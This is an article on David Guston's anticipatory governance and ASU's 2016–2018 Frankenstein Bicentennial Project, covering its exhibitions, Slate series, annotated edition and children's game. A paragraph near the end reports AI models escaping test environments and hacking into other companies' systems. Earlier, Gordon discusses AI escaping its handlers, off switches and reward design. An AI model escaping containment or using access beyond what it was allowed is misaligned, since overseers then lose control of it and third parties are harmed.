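# David H. Guston and Arizona State University's Frankenstein Bicentennial Project

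## Guston's ideas and the start of the project, to 2015

The Frankenstein Bicentennial Project was a set of exhibitions, film screenings, publications, games and museum activities through which Arizona State University (ASU) marked the 200th anniversary of Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein; or, The Modern Prometheus*. Shelley began the book in 1816 and published it in 1818, so the public celebrations ran from 2016 to 2018, after about four years of planning. The organizers wanted children, scientists and the general public to talk about creativity and responsibility in science and technology. The project's leaders were David H. Guston, a political scientist who studies how societies steer research, and Ed Finn, who directed ASU's Center for Science and the Imagination and held a post in the university's English department.

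Guston came to the novel from science policy. He earned a degree in technology and society at Yale and spent a summer as an intern at the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on new technologies. He earned a doctorate in political science at MIT in 1993, taught public policy at Rutgers University for ten years, and moved to ASU in January 2005. There he helped run the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes, a research unit on science policy, and became its co-director in 2008. He also directed the Center for Nanotechnology in Society from October 2005 to September 2016, and in July 2015 he became founding director of a new School for the Future of Innovation in Society.

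Guston worked out most of the ideas behind the Frankenstein project at ASU's nanotechnology center. In 2003 Congress passed a law on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a meter. The law required public input into research decisions and attention to social concerns within the research itself. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, then paid for two centers to study these issues. ASU's center received $6.2 million for its first five years.

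### Anticipatory governance

Guston calls his approach anticipatory governance. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston 2010) defined it as a capacity, spread through a whole society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". He placed it between two positions that he thought dominated the debate. One, "doing", was to let the technology come and expect everyone to adapt. The other, "banning", was to impose a moratorium, at least until someone had shown the technology to be safe. Guston saw many options between them, including licenses, liability rules, treaties, technical standards, codes of conduct, and public action "ranging from education to protest". This breadth matters for the later project because it makes a museum activity or a public reading a small part of governance.

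The approach has three main parts. For the first, foresight, Guston's center wrote several plausible futures for a technology and put them up for discussion, rather than predicting one and preparing for it. Guston traces "anticipation" to Latin roots that mean taking something into possession beforehand, and connects it with capability. In one workshop, the center's researchers joined a laboratory that was developing a table-top device to scan small samples of blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before any symptoms appeared. Guston reports that the laboratory's scientists changed the focus of their research afterward, though he does not describe the change.

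Public engagement is a two-way exchange between researchers and lay people. The center's most ambitious attempt at it was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of spring 2008, which brought lay citizens together at six US sites to deliberate on nanotechnology and human enhancement. The forum followed the Danish consensus conference, in which a panel of ordinary citizens studies a technical question and delivers a judgment. Guston concluded that such a group can judge a technology well while it is still taking shape. He also granted that it was reasonable to worry about the forum's online component and its demands on participants, and he asked who would ever run one to influence policy directly. Less demanding forms of engagement reached more people. The NISE Network, a US network of museums and science centers, was sending table-top nanotechnology demonstrations to more than 300 museums,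 and Guston's center added posters and a background paper on social issues for museum staff.

Integration means that social scientists and humanities scholars work alongside scientists and engineers, often in the laboratory. One of the center's projects trained ten doctoral students for twenty laboratory studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia. The students were meant to intervene as well as observe. According to Guston, the studies typically led scientists to reflect more on their work and change some of their laboratory practices.

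Guston insisted that the three belong together, because citizens need pictures of the future to deliberate about and people working in laboratories need to know what the public values. Work on that scale requires long-term funding, and in 2010 he was already warning that the NSF program that funded his center was due to end.

Guston answered three other objections in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014). Critics had argued that nanotechnology is too indistinct to govern, that the public knows almost nothing about it, and that scholars who work so closely with scientists become accomplices in the scientists' hubris. Guston replied that his approach may not be a complete solution, but it can bring in people whom earlier debates left out. The objection about public ignorance is relevant to the choice of *Frankenstein*, because few people have a view on nanotechnology but nearly everyone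 knows some version of the monster.

By this time Guston was also writing about responsible innovation, which means considering the purposes and likely social effects of research and development from the start. He co-wrote a framework for it in 2013 and the opening editorial of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation* in 2014. In their handbook chapter *Responsible research and innovation*, Stilgoe and Guston concede that such terms "may seem like truisms", but they think the ideas need restating because discussion of scientists' social responsibility had gone out of fashion. The Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes, in *Frankenstein Bicentennial*, listed the project under its responsible innovation program. The project's stated purpose also reflected these ideas. In Arizona State University's *What is life?*, the organizers promised to "infuse science and engineering endeavors with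 considerations of ethics" and to use storytelling and art to "empower public appraisal" of research, which is close to integration and engagement in plainer words.

### What Victor did wrong

In the novel, Victor Frankenstein, a rich and gifted young man from Geneva, loses his mother, goes away to study and discovers how to give life to dead flesh. He makes a being that Slate's *Why Frankenstein Is Still Relevant, Almost 200 Years After It Was Published* (2017) calls "nightmarishly ugly", and he abandons it. Alone, the creature teaches itself to speak and read, becomes an acute thinker, and comes to hate Victor for leaving it. It kills Victor's young brother, and a court hangs an innocent servant for the murder. The creature then finds Victor and asks him to make a companion of its own kind. Victor agrees, but he tears the unfinished second body apart because he fears what offspring the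 pair might have. In revenge, the creature kills Victor's closest friend and then, on Victor's wedding night, his bride. Victor chases it into the Arctic, where the explorer Robert Walton takes him aboard his ship and records the story in letters home. Victor dies on the ship. The creature mourns him and leaves across the ice, promising to burn itself to death.

On one reading, Victor's fault was to create life at all. The organizers acknowledge that the novel "can be read as the ultimate parable of scientific hubris", with Victor attempting what "he perhaps should have left to Nature", in Arizona State University's *Frankenstein*, a notice for the annotated edition that came out of the project in 2017. Victor supports this reading when he warns Walton "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge".

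The other reading is that Victor could be forgiven for making the creature but not for deserting it. The French sociologist of science Bruno Latour argued this in a 2012 essay, "Love Your Monsters", which a writer in The New Atlantis takes as a starting point for thinking about technology and ethics. For Latour, Victor's crime was that "he abandoned the creature to itself", and the lesson is that "we must care for our technologies as we do our children". The best evidence for this reading is what the creature says: "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend." Neither character is impartial, and Victor wavers on his own warning when he says, in almost his last words, that another may succeed where he failed.

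The project's leaders favored the second reading. Guston told Smithsonian magazine, in *What Frankenstein Can Still Teach Us 200 Years Later*, that the question at the core of the story is "What is our responsibility for the things or entities that we create?" Finn told the same magazine that the novel "takes a much more nuanced and open stance" on scientific freedom and responsibility than a word like "Frankenfood" suggests. The Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes described the novel as the story of "a scientist who failed to care for his creation" when it announced a book of essays from the project.

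This reading suited Guston because it implies that creators should stay and look after what they make, whereas blaming Victor for creating the creature would imply a ban. Most of Guston's options between doing and banning are ways of staying. Victor is also a good negative example of anticipatory governance because he works alone, tells nobody, and imagines only one future, in which a new species blesses him as its creator.

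The reading also suited a research university. The project's statement of purpose had ethical aims, but it also called the anniversary "a moment to unveil new scientific and technological marvels", especially in synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) and artificial intelligence. Organizers who thought creation itself was the crime would hardly have written that. A critic who already suspected Guston of being too close to the scientists would find some support here. Still, the reading's convenience does not make it wrong, and it fits the creature's own account of its life well.

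### The novel as an "object of care"

Guston, Finn and three colleagues made the scholarly case for this use of the book in a journal article, *Stitching Together Creativity and Responsibility* (Halpern, Sadowski and colleagues, 2016). The article treats *Frankenstein* as an "object of care", roughly a work that people in many fields already regard as theirs and can use to think together about what it means to look after something one has made. Jathan Sadowski was finishing a doctorate under Guston at the time, and another of the five, Joey Eschrich, worked at Finn's center.

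The article contains three short sketches of the novel, one each from literature, science and technology studies (the field that examines how science and society shape each other), and feminist studies, where scholars have long written about care and who provides it. The sketches are distinct but overlap, and all three support the authors' view that Shelley was less interested in warning against hubris than in how creators look after what they make, or neglect it.

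They then borrow a second term from sociology. A boundary object is something that different groups can each use for their own purposes while still recognizing it as the same thing, as hikers and geologists do with a map. They argue that universities are often organized in ways that prevent conversation between disciplines, and that people who deliberately build boundary objects around a text like *Frankenstein* can help start that conversation. They offer their own article as an example.

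The argument gives only partial support for public engagement, because it rests on interpretation by people inside the project and mostly discusses academic groups. But it does give a reason to expect a novel to work where a briefing on nanotechnology might not, since an engineer, a literature student and a museum visitor can all start from a story they half know. Whether children or scientists think differently after encountering the story is an empirical question that the project's researchers took up later.

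### From a spring idea to two workshops

In The State Press' *ASU scholars bring Frankenstein back to life* (2014), Guston told the student newspaper how the project began. The grant for his nanotechnology center was going to expire in 2015, and he was looking for something else to do on a large scale, to "see what kind of fun I might have". He could not remember exactly how he realized that 2018 would be the novel's bicentennial. He and Finn developed the idea in spring 2012, according to The State Press' *Planning for Frankenstein celebration starts years in advance* (2013). That fits Guston's reference at the closing events in October 2018 to the project's "six years of work at ASU", quoted in Huff's *Frankenstein bicentennial celebration*.

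ASU News' *ASU announces bicentennial celebration of Mary Shelley's 'Frankenstein'* probably dates from early 2013, since the student newspaper reported much the same plans that March. It lists Guston's consortium and Finn's center as joint leaders, with the university's libraries, art museum, ethics center and humanities institute among the contributors. The organizers were discussing with the Science Museum of Minnesota whether a major traveling exhibition on the novel and the real pursuit of artificial life was feasible. Shelley had written her story on a dare from Lord Byron, and Finn imagined new dares in which 18-year-olds and established authors around the world would compete to write about a future Prometheus. The organizers also planned a global festival of the best and worst of the 250-plus films based on the book, along with plays, a costume gala, and salons in the style of 1818,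 2018 and 2118.

Guston was open about wanting to promote the university. He said the project's "ultimate goal" was to draw global attention both to "ASU's brand of intellectual fusion", which he mentioned first, and to the difficult relationship between creativity and responsibility.

The project's first funding was an NSF grant of about $50,000 for a planning workshop. Finn was the principal investigator, with Guston and a third ASU researcher, Stephen Helms-Tillery, as co-investigators. Finn told the student newspaper that he would concentrate on the literary side. Guston talked about science demonstrations, including ones Shelley might have seen, such as galvanism, in which an electric current makes muscle contract. He said the project needed laboratory researchers who could turn their work into demonstrations for a table top or a museum.

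The workshop met on the Tempe campus from April 28 to 30, 2014, and drew people from universities, museums, libraries, schools and science publishing. Arizona State University's *Multi-disciplinary Workshop on Scientific Creativity and Societal Responsibility* lists eight working groups, on exhibits, a critical edition for scientists and engineers, film, theater, a massive open online course called "MOOCenstein", hands-on demonstrations about creating life, science fiction and the dare, and nonfiction science writing. A second workshop, in May 2015, covered only the critical edition. Arizona State University records that ethicists, historians, journalists, archivists, literature scholars, education researchers and digital publishing experts attended. Guston and Finn edited the resulting book with Jason Scott Robert, a bioethicist at ASU.

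The most ambitious of the 2013 plans seem not to have happened. Arizona State University's *Projects* lists no traveling exhibition, writing contest, global film festival or open online course among the projects and events for 2016 to 2018. Smaller events took their place. An exhibition opened in 2016 at Hayden Library on the Tempe campus, according to ASU News' *Frankenstein is alive (and still powerful) at ASU Libraries exhibit* (2016). The organizers put on individual film screenings in Arizona, and a Seattle cinema hosted a weekend of films and talks. The humanities institute, one of the partners in the announcement, held a symposium on monstrosity in April 2016, which The State Press (2016) described as the start of ASU's festivities. The planned theater became an evening of scenes from a new stage adaptation in October 2018.

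The Science Museum of Minnesota stayed on in a lesser role, as one of several advisers to Frankenstein200, according to Arizona State University. Frankenstein200 was an online game and set of museum kits for children that the NSF funded with a second grant. It brought Guston's table-top demonstrations to a far wider audience than a campus festival could have reached.

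## Exhibits, films, journalism and online reading, 2016 to 2018

The project's first program for the general public was "Frankenstein at 200", an exhibition on the first floor of Hayden Library in Tempe from August 30 to December 10, 2016. Bob Beard, the project's manager, curated it. The exhibition covered the world in which Shelley wrote and similar quandaries today. According to Arizona State University, the exhibition's questions for visitors included whether a social media hashtag is a living organism, whether a robot's painting is a work of art, and what new monsters people might imagine in response to new technologies.

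Artists had made objects to go with these questions. The State Press' *Bringing the library back to life* (2016) reported that Bobby Zokaites stripped down a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rebuilt it to paint. He spent hours preparing the machine and came to wonder whether he or the robot was the artist. Karla Elling, a graduate student, made sheets of paper by hand and wrote on them the names of things that might be alive, including a hashtag and kombucha, a fermented tea. Kombucha is full of living bacteria and yeast, though few people who drink it think of it as a creature, while a hashtag spreads and changes only when people copy it. Anyone who counts only one of them as alive has to say what life requires.

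Jennifer Duvernay, a librarian at ASU, liked the location because students would come across the exhibition on their way to study. The organizers also planned school trips and a book club meeting there. In September 2016, ASU News reported, Beard and three colleagues were going to Keen Halloween, a convention in Phoenix, to discuss Frankenstein from Shelley's original to Scooby-Doo and Franken Berry cereal. Project staff went along to recruit volunteers for a study of how the Frankenstein myth affects the public's understanding of science.

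### "The Spawn of Frankenstein" in Slate

The project reached a national audience in January 2017 through Future Tense, a partnership of ASU, the online magazine Slate and the Washington think tank New America. Its Futurography series covered one subject a month through expert articles, quizzes, surveys and occasional short stories. The January installment was "The Spawn of Frankenstein".

Slate's *Futurography* index lists twelve pieces, published between January 3 and February 6. Several were historical, on the science that inspired Shelley, the 19th-century dispute over animal experiments, and the spread of the prefix "Franken-". Kevin Esvelt, a bioengineer, wrote about how the novel helps him think about his work, and Alyssa Sims compared Victor with biohackers, people who do biology outside the usual institutions. Other articles covered opponents of vaccines and how the monster became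 sexy. In the last piece, Slate reported what its readers thought of the novel's legacy.

Jacob Brogan's opening article took much the same view of Victor as Guston and Finn. Brogan cited the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who saw nothing wrong with Victor's goals but blamed him for giving in to disgust instead of teaching the creature and teaching other people to accept it. Brogan also presented the opposing view, including the biographer Richard Holmes's description of the novel as "one of the most subversive attacks on modern science ever written". His own modern example in Slate was Facebook, whose power Mark Zuckerberg had sometimes disavowed. Brogan suggested that this neglect made the platform more monstrous.

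On February 2, New America held an afternoon of public panels in Washington to go with the series. According to New America's *The Spawn of Frankenstein*, the speakers included a bioethicist, a naval officer and a writer for the cartoon *Futurama*. Guston was on the final panel, "Fear of the Unknown", with Charlotte Gordon, a Mary Shelley biographer who had written the series' article on AI.

### What AI researchers could learn from Victor

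Gordon (2017), in *What Artificial Intelligence Researchers Can Learn From Frankenstein*, began with OpenAI, then a nonprofit, whose creation Elon Musk had announced in 2015. It promised to build safe AI and share its findings with everyone. Critics feared that open research would fall into the hands of a "Dr. Evil", or that AI would escape its handlers. Gordon replied that the best protection against an evil scientist is a good scientist, and that researchers solve problems best by asking one another for advice. She argued that an organization like OpenAI could easily have prevented three of Victor's mistakes.

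Victor's first mistake was to hide his work from his teacher and fellow scientists, which left him with nobody to turn to when the creature began to kill. Colleagues could have helped him change the creature's behavior or destroy it, and could have carried on after he died.

Victor also neglected the creature, running away when it woke and so giving up the chance to supervise and educate it. Gordon connected this duty with reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards, and scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check in full. Victor built no off switch and gave no thought to what the creature would do in pursuit of its goal, which Gordon took to be love. She compared the creature to a robot that breaks whatever is in its way while moving an object.

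Finally, in Gordon's account, Victor had too little money and did nothing to prepare society. The lack of money forced him to use decaying parts from different corpses, and the result was ugly, smelly and frightening. The creature also looked too human, which produced the "uncanny valley" effect, the unease people feel at an artificial figure that is almost human. Gordon concluded that AI probably won't kill us all, and that the odds of it doing so go down as more people work on the problem.

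The comparison between AI and the creature works best on neglect. In both cases, the creator remains responsible after the invention starts to work. Perkowitz (2018) points out in *Frankenstein Turns 200 and Becomes Required Reading for Scientists* that Alan Turing made a related suggestion in 1950, when he proposed building a thinking machine by starting with something like a child's mind and educating it.

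The robot example fits the novel less well. A reward function is the rule that scores a system's behavior in training, and the harm Gordon describes comes from what the designers left out of that rule. Victor wrote no such rule, and the creature came to want company without anyone intending it. The creature also kills for revenge, as Gordon herself says at the end, so the murders are not side effects. The creature better illustrates a system that acquires aims its maker never chose.

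Gordon also relies on details that are not in the book. In the novel, Victor comes from a rich family and picks the creature's features for their beauty. The square head comes from the films. The novel's villagers drive the creature off with stones, and it runs away without killing any of them. Gordon's argument about funding has little support without the details from outside the book, though Victor certainly did nothing to prepare anyone.

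Her modern example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which hostile users had posting racist and antisemitic remarks in less than 24 hours. This supports her point about supervision but weakens the comparison with the creature, which went bad because everyone avoided it. The uncanny valley is also no help in thinking about much of AI, which doesn't resemble a person. A researcher quoted in Alphr's *Frankenstein, AI and humanity's love of fearing technology* remarked that nobody was bothered about how human AlphaGo appeared. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, had played millions of games against itself, which she called "almost an entirely different way of learning".

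The remedy is now the weakest part of the argument. In a 2015 interview reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman said the group had no shareholders to enrich and that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and has kept its strongest models closed. Even if it had stayed open, a large team does not guarantee good judgment. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, makes this point in an essay for the project's annotated edition, which Perkowitz reviewed. The Manhattan Project employed thousands of people to build the atomic bomb, but secrecy cut them off from the rest of society much as Victor had cut himself off from his family and friends. Douglas thinks "technical sweetness", the pleasure of seeing the pieces of a problem fit together, can blind scientists to the consequences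 of their work.

Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters* contrasts the novel with a poem by Goethe in which magic causes a disaster and more skillful magic ends it. People who trust technology to repair its own damage are following the poem, and Gordon's faith in good scientists is also closer to the poem than to the novel. The article presents *Frankenstein* as a precautionary tale, which is closer to the reading that Guston and Finn rejected.

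Finn and Guston wrote their own essay for The Wall Street Journal, "'Frankenstein' Has Become a True Monster". Their introduction to the annotated edition, written with Jason Scott Robert, treats computing, like synthetic biology and climate engineering, as a technology with "real and even existential risks". Perkowitz quotes the questions they ask about all three: who sets the agenda for research, who chooses the problems and the solutions, and who shares in the benefits. Gordon's article hardly addresses these questions. Altman was offering everyone the use of what OpenAI made, whereas Guston's approach to governance is mostly about giving people a say in whether to make it.

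### Film nights and the Emerge festival, 2017

Finn's center began a film series, "Unexpected Frankensteins", on January 26, 2017, while the Slate series was still running. The organizers chose films that share the novel's themes but have no Gothic monster. A local scholar introduced the film and took questions before the screening at FilmBar, a cinema in Phoenix, according to the Center for Science and the Imagination's *Flatliners* listing. KJZZ, a local radio station, reported in *Unexpected Frankensteins* (2017) that the series would run until the end of 2017, but the university's list of events includes only three screenings.

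The first was *Weird Science*, in which two teenage boys use a computer to create a woman. *Flatliners*, shown in August, is about medical students who stop their own brain activity to find out what death is like. The July film was *Her* (2013), Spike Jonze's romance about a lonely man who falls in love with an AI system. It is useful to compare with the novel because it reverses nearly everything. The AI is charming, people accept it easily, and it eventually leaves the man.

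Emerge, ASU's annual festival of art, science and technology, took Frankenstein as its theme on February 25, 2017. Ruth Wylie, one of the directors, told The State Press (2017) that visitors would not see "that many green monsters with neck bolts". Admission was free, and the festival coincided with the night ASU opens its laboratories and studios to the public.

Arizona State University's *Emerge 2017* (2017) describes the children's activities there. Children made "Frankentoys" from parts of different stuffed animals, and the organizers asked them whether people should create new forms of life and whether there should be laws about it. They could also build a battery, or fit the motor from an electric toothbrush to a "scribbler" that drew by itself. The organizers then asked whether the child or the scribbler was the artist, the same question that Zokaites's Roomba had raised in the library.

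Another exhibit, by the art professor David Bowen, consisted of small helium blimps carrying houseflies. Sensors tracked the flies' movements and used them to steer each blimp. The curator, Hannah Rodgers, said the work had "no practical application" and was "just about thinking" about where a natural system ends and a mechanical one begins. Karolina Sobecka presented a proposal to store data in the DNA of bacteria that rise into the clouds and return to the ground in rain. She used a small wind tunnel to show how clover helps to lift bacteria into the air. Athena Aktipis and Carlo Maley, researchers at ASU, brought kombucha, which they had begun brewing in their kitchen and were studying as a model of how different species cooperate. Maley hoped it might suggest ways to keep out harmful bacteria. Visitors could also practice a playful form of Guston's foresight by using specially designed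 tarot cards to invent and discuss futures.

Emerge let the public talk with researchers about unfinished work, which is a large part of what Guston means by engagement. But neither the program nor the student newspaper's report mentions any way for visitors' views to reach a laboratory afterward. Arizona State University's *Emerge 2016* page reports that 3,800 people attended that year's festival in person and 105,000 followed it online. The university's accounts of the 2017 festival, the library exhibition and the film nights give no attendance figures.

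### Frankenbook

Frankenbook was a free online edition of the novel. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for it with a grant, and ASU built it with the MIT Media Lab and MIT Press on an open-source platform. Readers could customize the text by theme, such as science, politics, ethics, historical context or the novel's legacy. More than 60 scholars and other experts had annotated the text. Readers could reply to these notes, discuss the text with one another, or submit notes of their own. ASU intended the edition for students, teachers, book clubs and enthusiasts.

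Its printed companion was *Frankenstein: Annotated for Scientists, Engineers, and Creators of All Kinds*, which MIT Press published in 2017. It combined the 1818 text with notes by nearly 50 contributors, seven essays and discussion questions.

Frankenbook allowed more two-way exchange than the exhibition or the Slate articles, because a reader's comment could appear beside an expert's. The university's description does not include the number of readers or of comments from the public, so it is unclear how much exchange took place.

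The radio program Science Friday sent its listeners to the site in early 2018, when its book club was reading the novel. The novelist Elizabeth Bear and the bioethicist Josephine Johnston, who both wrote essays for the printed edition, were the guests for the club's final discussion on February 9. Science Friday's *What You Said* describes a 10th-grade student called Tony who rang the program for help with his homework. The staff thought it was a prank until his whole class and their teacher called, leaving more than 50 voicemails. The calls are good evidence that a teacher can get a class talking about the book, but they don't show that anyone in the class used Frankenbook.

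### The closing events, October 2018

The project ended with four days of live events. On October 18 Max Brooks, the author of *World War Z*, spoke about zombies as analogies for real problems and about how scientists can explain themselves better to the public. Two days later the Southwest Shakespeare Company performed scenes from its new stage version of the novel. Huff reports that Guston, the playwright and the director helped explain hidden meanings between scenes. The company staged the full play from October 27 to November 10.

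The ASU Chamber Orchestra gave concerts on October 20 and 21, in Tempe and Mesa. They performed *Frankenstein!!*, HK Gruber's piece for orchestra and a singer-narrator, and then played a new score live to the 1931 film, which did more than any other to make the mad scientist and his monster famous. The project finished with this film, after a film series that had avoided both characters. The organizers encouraged people to arrive early to see exhibits by artists and scientists, according to Arizona State University's notice *Frankenstein! Concert at Mesa Arts Center*.

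### AI after the project

People still use the novel to talk about AI. When Guillermo del Toro's film of *Frankenstein* came out in 2025, WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station, aired a program on what the story can teach about AI. Del Toro said his concern was "not artificial intelligence, but natural stupidity". In 2026, Public Books' *Victor Frankenstein, ABD* reviewed the film together with the project's annotated edition and compared Victor, a gifted undergraduate who drops out, to today's tech disruptors.

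Michael Falk, a literary scholar, thinks this habit does harm. In *Artificial Stupidity*, he uses "Frankenstein Syndrome" for the fear that AI will become superhuman and escape human control. He accepts that superintelligence is possible, but argues that excitement about it distracts the public from nearer problems. Recent events have weakened his case by making loss of control one of those nearer problems. In October 2026, Finn opened a column by referring to advanced models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that had escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies' systems.

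*The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) is the first of a planned series of columns for Future Tense Fiction. In it, Finn argues that stories about what AI might be shape what it becomes. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including fiction about AI, and they take on different identities when a user's instructions suggest a role. Anthropic has trained some models on stories in which an AI assistant gives sound advice in ethically ambiguous situations. Stories also affect the people who build AI, though Finn thinks these people often misread them. He cites Altman, who referred to *Her* when he introduced a new version of ChatGPT.

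The novelist Cory Doctorow had made an earlier version of this argument in his essay for the annotated edition, which Slate published as *Sci-Fi Doesn't Predict the Future. It Influences It* (2017). He thought that science fiction influences the future, through the stories that catch the public's imagination, rather than predicting it. If anyone could predict the future, he wrote, it would be inevitable and nothing we did would matter. Finn's column adds a more direct route, in which the machine learns partly from the stories.

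Finn's examples are good evidence that stories can change how a model behaves, but they don't show how much stories matter compared with the rest of a model's training or the money behind it, which Finn also stresses. He describes an industry whose advocates call AI extremely dangerous and insist that they must build it as fast as possible. Like Doctorow, he denies that any of this is inevitable and attributes the present rush to human choices.

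## Frankenstein200, the online game and museum kits, 2015 to 2018

The project's work for children had its own NSF grant, award 1516684, which ran from August 2015 to July 2019. The grant record, *Increasing Learning and Efficacy about Emerging Technologies through Transmedia Engagement*, gives the amount as $1,800,204. Some press reports put it at $3 million. In *Arizona State Wins Grant To Tackle Frankensteinian Questions*, Schaffhauser (2015) expected the funding to reach that total over four years. Finn was the principal investigator. The co-investigators were Guston, Ruth Wylie from Finn's center, and Rae Ostman and Steve Gano from Guston's new school.

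The money came from an NSF program for science learning outside the classroom. The investigators wanted to test the effects of transmedia, which means telling one story or running one activity across several media. They expected that people who combined a website with museum activities and making things at home would become more interested in science and technology and more skilled with digital tools. They also expected participants to gain "feelings of efficacy" about the social questions that science raises. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can succeed at a kind of task, which here included civic participation. In the 2016 poster *Transmedia Museum*, Finn, Gano and Wylie hoped participants would recognize "that they can become active participants in science-in-society conversations" and bring about change as a result.

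This hypothesis let researchers measure part of Guston's anticipatory governance. They could use a questionnaire to find out whether a child felt more capable after a week of activities, but not to test the last step of the hypothesis, whether the child would grow up to have any influence.

### From a digital museum to a game

The website was originally planned as a digital museum. Scientific American's *Researchers Reanimate Frankenstein to Bring Science to Life* described a museum with no permanent collection, where anyone could create and curate exhibits. It was due to launch in fall 2017 and open formally in 2018. The Bakken Museum in Minneapolis, which specializes in electricity and medicine, was preparing a physical exhibition on Shelley's life that people could draw on for stories to upload. The plan also included a table-top museum kit, "Frankenstein's Footlocker", and a set of home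 activities, "Frankenstein's Workbench". Finn told the magazine that he wanted to get people thinking about the ethics of fields like synthetic biology and robotics without "hitting them over the head with the ethical questions".

The project kept the kit and the home activities, but by October 2017 it had replaced the digital museum with an alternate reality game, which plays out through websites, emails, videos and other ordinary channels as if its events were real. Arizona State University's *Frankenstein200* describes an original story, made with filmmakers and game designers, that still used objects from real museum collections. It gives no reason for the change. On its 2016 poster, the team listed two worries that may explain it: how to get people more deeply involved, and how to move them between the physical and digital parts. A serial gives a ten-year-old a reason to come back, and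 it doesn't need visitors who already have something to contribute, as a digital museum that starts empty does.

Members of the public would have decided what to show in the museum and what to say about it, but in the game they followed a script written by others and made one large decision at the end. The change was a loss for a project about giving people a say in technology, even if the game suited children better.

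### The laboratory of Tori Frankenstein

The game was for players aged 10 to 14, according to SciStarter's *Frankenstein Outside the Castle*. Its scientist, Dr. Victoria "Tori" Frankenstein, is a fifth-generation descendant of Victor who wants to clear the family name. She runs the Laboratory for Innovation and Fantastical Exploration (L.I.F.E.) and recruits students to study what makes us human.

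New recruits took a personality test with simple picture questions, then received an email inviting them to join the laboratory as junior research assistants. The test also collected research data from players before the story began. Beard, Finn and colleagues (2019) called it a "personality quiz/self-efficacy pretest".

The story had ten episodes and took about 30 days, with an email reminder roughly every three days. Each episode opened with a video from one of Tori's two assistants, Mya (spelled Maya in some accounts), who works on genetics and biochemistry, or Xavier, who works on machine learning and AI. The player then solved puzzles, read a group chat and a feed of related material, and looked up terms in an encyclopedia called the Athenaeum. School Library Journal's reviewer found the assistants' appeals for help convincing and recommended the program, particularly to home-schooling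 families, but warned that some of the reading was quite challenging.

In the first episode, Mya signs off in a hurry, shaken by the result of her DNA test. In the third, she tells the player about chimeras, organisms with DNA from more than one source, and wonders whether she is one. In the fifth, more tests show that her genome is full of non-human entries.

Xavier is building a chatbot. He thinks bots will soon drive our cars and cook our dinners. In the fourth episode he gets the chatbot working and connects it to the website so that players can talk to it. NISE Network's *Museum Partner Workshop* (2017), a set of training slides for museum staff, outlined this episode as one in which the player helps the chatbot learn and discusses with Xavier whether a machine could ever be creative. In the sixth episode the chatbot starts to behave strangely, and Xavier is convinced that it is his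 fault. In the seventh it dies, and a heartbroken Xavier asks Mya to help him find out why.

The two plots meet in the eighth episode, when Mya and Xavier discover that the chatbot left them a clue before it died. With the player's help, they find proof that Tori is responsible for Mya's strange DNA. They confront Tori, who admits that Mya is herself an experiment.

Xavier's plot is about how far a maker is responsible for a system that behaves in ways he never intended. He rashly releases the chatbot to the public as soon as it works. But when it goes wrong, he tries to understand what happened instead of running away as Victor did. The chatbot also turns out to have helped expose the wrongdoing, so a player who expected the AI to be the monster has to reconsider.

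Mya's plot is about consent and what a scientist owes to a person she has made or altered. It complicates Guston and Finn's favored reading of the novel, in which Victor's crime was desertion. Tori, by contrast, keeps Mya close, gives her a job and experiments on her without telling her. Staying with a creation is not enough if the creator treats it badly. Latour's advice to care for our technologies as we do our children also doesn't settle what to do when the technology is a person with views of her own.

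In the last episode Mya asks the player what she should do. If she lets Tori continue, she could learn more about what she is, but she doesn't trust Tori. If she runs, she leaves everything behind, and Tori might try to recapture her. Arizona State University's page for players who had finished, *Mya Escapes! / Mya Stays!*, names both endings in its title. In the novel the creature has to beg Victor for a companion and Victor decides alone, whereas the game has the player decide with the creature's interests in mind. The game doesn't offer the option of reporting Tori to someone outside the laboratory, which many adults would think of first. The choice also doesn't involve the laws, codes and public pressure that Guston counted as governance.

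### The seven museum activities

Museum visitors could take part without registering. The kit contained seven activities, each with an illustrated booklet for visitors and a guide for staff. The training slides grouped the activities by the science they introduced.

The scribbling robot was one of two activities under AI and robotics. In the other, visitors built an automaton, a mechanical toy that imitates a living thing, from a plastic food container, skewers and foam discs. NISE Network's *Facilitator Guide to Automata* encourages staff to mention that such machines were very popular in Shelley's lifetime and may have inspired her. Staff then asked visitors how to tell a machine from a living creature, and whether Victor's creature was to blame for his crimes.

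Three activities came under genetic engineering and synthetic biology. In Frankentoy, which had also been offered at the Emerge festival, children used Velcro to attach any limbs to any toy body. NISE Network's *Facilitator Guide to Frankentoy* suggests starting with animal parts and adding doll parts later, because some people are uneasy about mixing animals with humans and this order lets visitors notice whether their feelings change. The activity ends with questions Victor faced about the second creature: whether the first deserves a mate, and what might happen if there were two. Children could also make a creature out of dough that conducts electricity and give it a light, a buzzer or a motor. Staff asked them "Who takes care of it?", a question Victor did not consider. The third activity was a light-up monster mask.

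The scientific link is strongest in Frankentoy, where mixing body parts gives a rough picture of altering an organism, and weakest in the dough activity. According to NISE Network's *Facilitator Guide to Dough Creature*, children should learn that researchers can produce agricultural products from cell cultures, but the activity has them complete a circuit.

The last two activities were about the science of Shelley's time. In Battery Stack, visitors built a voltaic pile, an early battery. In Spark of Life, a visitor put one hand on a steel plate and the other on a copper plate, and a meter showed a tiny current as the visitor's body completed the circuit. Staff explained that Shelley knew of electrical experiments on animals and human corpses, and asked how visitors would have felt about them. NISE Network's *Facilitator Guide to Spark of Life* then includes two questions about the present,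 whether visitors would get a brain chip to move a paralyzed arm and whether they would get one to become better at sports. The technology is much the same in both cases, so anyone who says yes to the first and no to the second has to explain why the purpose matters.

### The scribbling robot

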